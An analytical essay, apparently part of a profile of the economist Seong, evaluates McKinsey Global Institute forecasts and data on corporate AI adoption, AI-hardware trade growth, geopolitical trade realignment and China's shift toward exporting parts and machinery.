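The paper looks too optimistic about full absorption, which is a better test. *The Widening AI Value Gap* (2025), a study of more than 1,250 companies by the consulting firm BCG, found that 5 percent were getting value from AI at scale. Another 35 percent were expanding their use of it and seeing some returns, and 60 percent saw little or no gain in revenue or costs. BCG measured results and MGI measured use, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, getting from 5 percent in 2025 to anything like 35 percent in 2030 would require a very steep rise.

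A Hong Kong survey, the *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), likewise reports that execution often lags behind ambition. According to HKU, most companies had started using AI, but only a small proportion had expanded it enough to affect profits much, and nearly half said returns fell short of what they had expected. The main obstacles were old structures, a shortage of skilled people and inconsistent plans, rather than the technology. BCG's *The AI Adoption Puzzle* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that companies install AI without changing how their employees work. Deloitte and BCG both sell help with these problems, but Seong and his co-authors had also written in 2018 that AI would pay off only after companies reorganised around it.

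The evidence on gaps between companies is mixed. OECD's *Fostering an inclusive digital transformation as AI spreads among firms* found that large firms typically adopt AI at twice the rate of small ones, and that the most productive firms adopt it at nearly twice the rate of the least productive. BCG found that the top 5 percent of companies it studied were pulling further ahead. These findings fit the prediction about front-runners, but those companies may be ahead because they are well run in general, rather than because of AI. Nothing yet confirms that front-runners will double their cash flow or that the rest will lose a fifth of theirs.

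The 2018 paper's prediction that highly skilled workers would gain is more doubtful. *Reskilling China* also predicted this, and both predate generative AI. The Penn Wharton researchers found that the occupations most exposed to it are around the 80th percentile of earnings. They also found that employment in jobs AI could do completely had fallen by 0.75 percent since 2021, which is too small a change to prove much.

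Productivity is the hardest part to judge. In one study that Cunningham cites, employees with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive in the first month and about 25 percent after three. Gains like that in one kind of job can take years to show up in a whole economy, and national accounts don't measure AI's contribution separately. The 2018 paper also predicted a delay. In its simulation, the costs came first, the net gain rose sharply after five to ten years, and AI added at least three times as much to growth by 2030 as in the first five years. Disappointing growth up to 2023 is consistent with that prediction, but it isn't evidence for it, because growth would also have been disappointing if AI were never going to add much.

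The take-off should come between 2023 and 2028, so growth over the next two years will be a much better test of the forecast than growth over the last eight. If AI had added nothing to world output by the end of 2026, reaching $13 trillion by 2030 would take roughly 3 to 4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would about double the world's usual growth rate. AI has probably added something already, and it is improving faster than Seong and co-authors assumed. But companies would have to reorganise much more quickly than they have so far, so a gain of that size is more likely to come after 2030 than before.

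## What does he say now about trade and AI?

Seong now writes about AI mainly as hardware that countries trade. In March 2026, he and five co-authors reported that trade in chips, servers and other AI-related goods grew by almost 40 percent in 2025, accounting for about a third of the growth in world trade. They also argued that China is shifting its exports from finished products to the parts and machines that other countries' factories need. Trade figures from later in 2026 strongly support the AI finding but only partly support the argument about China, because its exports of consumer goods have started growing again.

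### From China to world trade

After the China papers, Seong wrote about Asia and then about the world. The turning point was the McKinsey Global Institute's *Global flows*, published in November 2022. Seong and his co-authors found that no region was self-sufficient and that trade had held up well. They disagreed with the many people who were predicting the end of globalisation because of the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

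They also found that goods were no longer the fastest-growing part of globalisation. Flows of services, international students and intellectual property grew about twice as fast as flows of goods from 2010 to 2019, according to an extract in The Economic Times. Data flows, which the 2018 paper counted as a minor channel of growth, grew by nearly 50 percent a year. AI hardware has since helped goods catch up. The World Trade Organization (WTO) expects goods trade to grow by 3.9 percent in 2026 and services trade by 3.3 percent, though the war with Iran has also slowed services by raising the cost of aviation fuel.

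Seong took the same message to newspapers and conferences. Woetzel and Seong (2023) wrote in *Global connections*, published in China Daily, that the world's ties were "evolving not retreating". Later that year, Seong said at a McKinsey media event in Seoul that Asian countries were now so large a part of the world economy that "they can shape a new era" (*Korea projected to join world's top 7 economies by 2040*, The Korea Times). He was gloomier about ageing, noting that South Korea's fertility rate had dropped to 0.78 children per woman and that Shanghai's was 0.7. He added that labour shortages would force difficult choices, such as bringing in workers from abroad. MGI's reports don't usually come this close to discussing policy.

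He now works on a series about the "geometry" of global trade, which began in January 2024. He is the first-listed author of McKinsey's *Geopolitics and global trade* (2024). The first report simulated what would happen if countries traded more with their political friends. In the simulation, countries depended on fewer suppliers, with trade concentration rising by 13 percent on average, and economic growth was weaker.

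### How MGI measures geopolitical distance

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) uses votes in the United Nations General Assembly from 2005 to 2022 to estimate how closely countries are aligned politically. It places each country on a scale from 0 to 10 based on those votes, and the distance between two countries is the gap between their positions. By this measure, Germany and Russia are about eight points apart, the United States and China more than eight, and the United States and Türkiye about three.

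MGI then averages the distances over all trade, weighted by value. If a country does half its trade with a partner 8 points away and half with a partner 2 points away, its average is 5. If it shifts half of its trade with the distant partner to the closer one, the average drops to 3.5 without any change in how countries vote.

According to McKinsey Global Institute's *Geopolitics and the geometry of global trade* (2025), the world average fell from about 3.5 in the early 2010s to 3.1 in 2023, then barely moved in 2024. It fell by 1.2 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 0.9 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, so 2025 was not a sharp break despite that year's large tariff increases.

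MGI calls the measure imperfect. It uses only 201 votes, about 15 percent of the total, which MGI chose from a list that the US State Department considers important. The votes stop in 2022, so they miss events such as the one in February 2025, when the United States voted with Russia against a resolution on Ukraine that European countries backed. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has no vote at the United Nations and therefore no score. MGI is surely right that AI hardware moves mostly between politically aligned economies, but that claim must rest partly on common sense.

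### AI hardware and tariffs in 2025

McKinsey Global Institute's *Geopolitics and the geometry of global trade* (2026) covers the United States, China, the European Union, India, Brazil, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and all their trading partners. Together these account for more than 90 percent of world trade. Trade grew faster than the world economy in 2025 according to the summary, but at roughly the same rate according to the main text. Either way, it grew, although many people had expected it to shrink after American tariffs rose to their highest level since the Second World War.

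McKinsey's *AI-related goods lead global trade growth* (2026) reports that trade in AI-related goods grew by about 37 percent and trade as a whole by 6.5 percent. These goods are still only about 7 percent of trade, according to McKinsey's (2026) summary of an event where Seong spoke. These figures are consistent. If 7 percent is the share after the year's growth, the goods started at about 5.5 percent of trade, and their 37 percent growth added 2 percentage points to trade growth, a little under a third of the total. Mealha (2026), in *The biggest winners and losers of the tariff war*, gives their share of world trade as more than 35 percent, probably confusing it with their growth rate.

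The United States built about half of the world's new data-centre capacity in 2025, and its trade in AI-related goods rose by about 66 percent, or $220 billion. China was the second-largest builder, but export controls kept it from buying some of the most advanced chips for much of the year. Its trade in these goods rose by only 16 percent, or $85 billion. In 2017, Seong and his co-authors had treated this dependence on foreign chips as a future problem.

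Meanwhile, trade between the United States and China fell by about 30 percent. The table shows how this decline and the AI boom affected American imports.

| Change in US goods imports, 2024 to 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| AI-related goods | +180 |
| Stockpiling ahead of tariffs | +131 |
| Replacements for Chinese goods | +83 |
| Goods from China | −130 |
| Other goods, such as cars and fuel | −114 |
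| **Total** | **+150** |

American buyers replaced about two-thirds of what they stopped buying from China. India supplied smartphones and ASEAN countries supplied laptops, which cost 20 percent more on average than the Chinese ones had. Few companies moved production back to the United States. Chinese exporters found other buyers for only about $55 billion of the $130 billion in lost sales, and many had to cut prices to do it.

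### A "factory to the factories"

The main claim Seong and his co-authors make about China is that it now supplies other manufacturers as well as shoppers. Smartphones are the clearest case. China's smartphone exports fell by about $15 billion in 2025, while its exports of phone components rose by a similar amount. Many of those components went to India, so much of what is inside an Indian-made phone still comes from China.

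Most of the growth in parts and machinery came from demand in emerging economies, which needed equipment for the factories they were building, rather than from replacing lost American sales. China already accounted for just over 40 percent of the world's exports of intermediate and capital goods (parts, materials and machinery), and it supplied about half of the growth in 2025.

The McKinsey Global Institute (2026) has since published regional updates, with Seong first among the people leading the work. They allow a comparison with the first half of 2026:

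| China's exports | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate goods | +9% | +27% |
| Capital goods | +5% | +14% |
| Consumer goods | −2% | +6% |

Intermediate goods made up almost three-quarters of China's export growth in those six months, so the first half of the claim looks stronger than it did in March. The second half, that China is moving away from consumer goods, looks weaker. The value of China's consumer goods exports fell in 2025 because prices averaged 8 percent less, even though Chinese companies shipped about 5 percent more goods. In 2026 the value rose again too, led by smartphones and by electric and hybrid cars.

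The finding also overlaps with the one about AI, because memory chips, which were among the fastest-growing exports in 2026, count as both AI-related and intermediate goods. The AI boom therefore explains some of China's apparent move towards supplying factories. The exports of valves, batteries and machinery are better evidence of a lasting change in what China makes.

### How far to trust the figures

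The biggest uncertainty is which goods count as AI-related. MGI includes semiconductors, graphics cards, routers and servers, though it acknowledges that buyers also use these for other things. Customs records don't distinguish a memory chip for a data centre from one for a phone. Counting goods with other uses inflates MGI's total, while leaving out the cooling, power and construction equipment that data centres need lowers it.

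China's total seems to depend heavily on how "AI-related" goods are defined. An increase of $85 billion, or 16 percent, implies a starting point of about $530 billion, while the American figures imply about $330 billion. By this measure, China traded far more "AI-related" goods than the United States in 2024 and somewhat more in 2025, when the United States was building far more data centres. The most likely explanation is that a large part of China's total is ordinary chips on their way into or out of electronics factories.

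The WTO's definition is broader and includes about 100 product lines besides semiconductors, servers and telecommunications equipment. Those goods made up 15 percent of trade and 43 percent of its growth in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth*. The exact share of growth evidently depends on the definition, but under both definitions it was well above AI-related goods' share of trade.

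Many of MGI's figures for 2025 are also annualised, meaning that its researchers scaled up the months of data they had to a full year, for instance by multiplying an eleven-month total by twelve-elevenths. This works badly when trade is uneven across the year, as it was in 2025. The American trade deficit was 70 percent above its 2024 level in the first quarter and 25 percent below its year-earlier level in the fourth. The error is probably small for the United States, since MGI evidently had data from late in the year.

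Stockpiling is a more serious problem, because it accounts for $131 billion of a $150 billion rise in American imports. Seong and his co-authors respond by counting it separately. Most of it was gold and pharmaceutical ingredients, which companies rushed in before tariffs that never came. Without it, American imports were nearly flat. Later figures support their argument. From January to May 2026, imports of the stockpiled goods dropped and total American imports fell by about 5 percent, while AI-related imports nearly doubled to $260 billion. If companies had merely been stockpiling servers in 2025, they would have bought fewer in 2026.

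Keaten (2026), in *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*, reported that the WTO also found rapid growth in trade in AI-related goods, at 16 percent in 2024, 31 percent in 2025 and 67 percent in the first half of 2026. The WTO's chief economist said its forecasters had expected the boom to fade. These goods accounted for 47 percent of trade growth in the first half of 2026, compared with the third that MGI found for 2025, though the WTO and MGI define the goods differently.

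These figures measure value, however, and prices have risen. Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026) puts growth in all goods trade in that half-year at 15 percent by value but only 3.5 percent by volume. Higher energy prices and strong demand for AI hardware each explain part of the gap. China's imports of chips and related goods rose by 72 percent in the first half of 2026, which MGI attributes partly to higher chip prices. The slow growth of 2025 is clearly over, but a dollar total doesn't show whether China is getting the most advanced chips.

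The hardest dispute to settle is about Southeast Asia's exports. ASEAN's exports grew by nearly 14 percent in 2025, and critics suspect that some of those goods are Chinese products that companies relabel, or barely assemble, to avoid American tariffs. Seong and his co-authors reply that some analysts estimate Chinese inputs make up well under half the value of the finished goods that ASEAN sells to the United States. They also point out that ASEAN's exports grew faster than its imports, which suggests that local factories are adding more value.

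The first reply is fairly good. In the previous year's edition, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that China contributed about 25 percent of the value of Vietnam's electronics exports in 2023, up from about 10 percent in 2015. That share is far too small for relabelling to be the main explanation, although an average cannot rule out fraud in particular shipments.

The second reply was always weak, because total exports and imports include a lot of trade that doesn't involve the United States or China. It is also no longer true. In the first three months of 2026, ASEAN's imports grew by 18 percent, its exports by 14 percent, and its imports from China by 24 percent. These figures don't prove the critics right, since a country building factories also imports more machinery.

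### What he adds in person

Seong's fullest recent interview is with Fortune, in *China is becoming a 'factory to the factories'* (Ang, 2026). "We may buy fewer 'Made in China' goods", he said, but he expected more of what people buy to contain Chinese parts. So far he is right about the parts. American shoppers are buying fewer finished goods from China, but the world as a whole is not.

He also told Ang that ASEAN had acted as a "matchmaker" between suppliers and buyers and had stopped the global supply chain from falling apart. "Matchmaker" seems to be his own word, since the report calls the region a "connector". His claim that ASEAN prevented a break-up also goes further than the report, which shows that ASEAN gained from the rerouting of trade but not what would have happened without it.

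He said companies redirect investment along political lines faster than trade because "money can move faster than physical networks." That is plausible, but the comparison Ang gives with it is faulty. Ang compares a 13 percent fall in the geopolitical distance of investment with a 7 percent fall for trade "last year", but the 7 percent is MGI's figure for 2017 to 2024. Trade's fall in 2025 alone was 1.2 percent.

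Elsewhere in the interview, Seong mostly repeats the team's findings. His remark that the return of manufacturing to home or nearby countries "is not happening at a global scale" closely follows the 2025 edition. He calls tariffs "short-term splashes" and political realignment a structural wave, the same image that Devesa used with Mealha and that appears in the report's subtitle. DHL (2026) independently supports his view that globalisation is continuing. Its tracker of international business also shows no general weakening of ties between countries, though a delivery company has a commercial interest in that result.

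His prediction that the realignment will last is too broad. The WTO reported in October that signs of a wider split between rival blocs had eased, but that the United States and China were separating faster. That fits MGI's own data, in which trade has shifted towards politically close countries mainly for the United States, China and the European Union, and hardly at all for India, Brazil or ASEAN.

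In May 2026, Seong discussed the research with Shubham Singhal, MGI's chairman, at an online McKinsey event. McKinsey published only a summary, so it is unclear which of them said what. The new material in the summary is mostly advice. About 75 percent of foreign direct investment now goes to industries such as AI infrastructure and advanced manufacturing, and McKinsey recommends that executives use investment to see where trade will go next. The summary also wrongly gives $175 billion as the total of China's exports of parts and machinery, when that was the increase.

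The Project Syndicate article by Devesa and colleagues is mostly a short version of the report, but it adds two ideas. They suggest that AI's effect on trade has had little attention "perhaps because" so much of that trade is between friendly economies, which have less to quarrel about. They also say that geopolitics is changing who trades with whom, while technology and economic development determine what they buy. This distinction works well for AI hardware. American companies wanted servers because of AI, and politics had less effect on where they bought them, since China had never sold the United States many.
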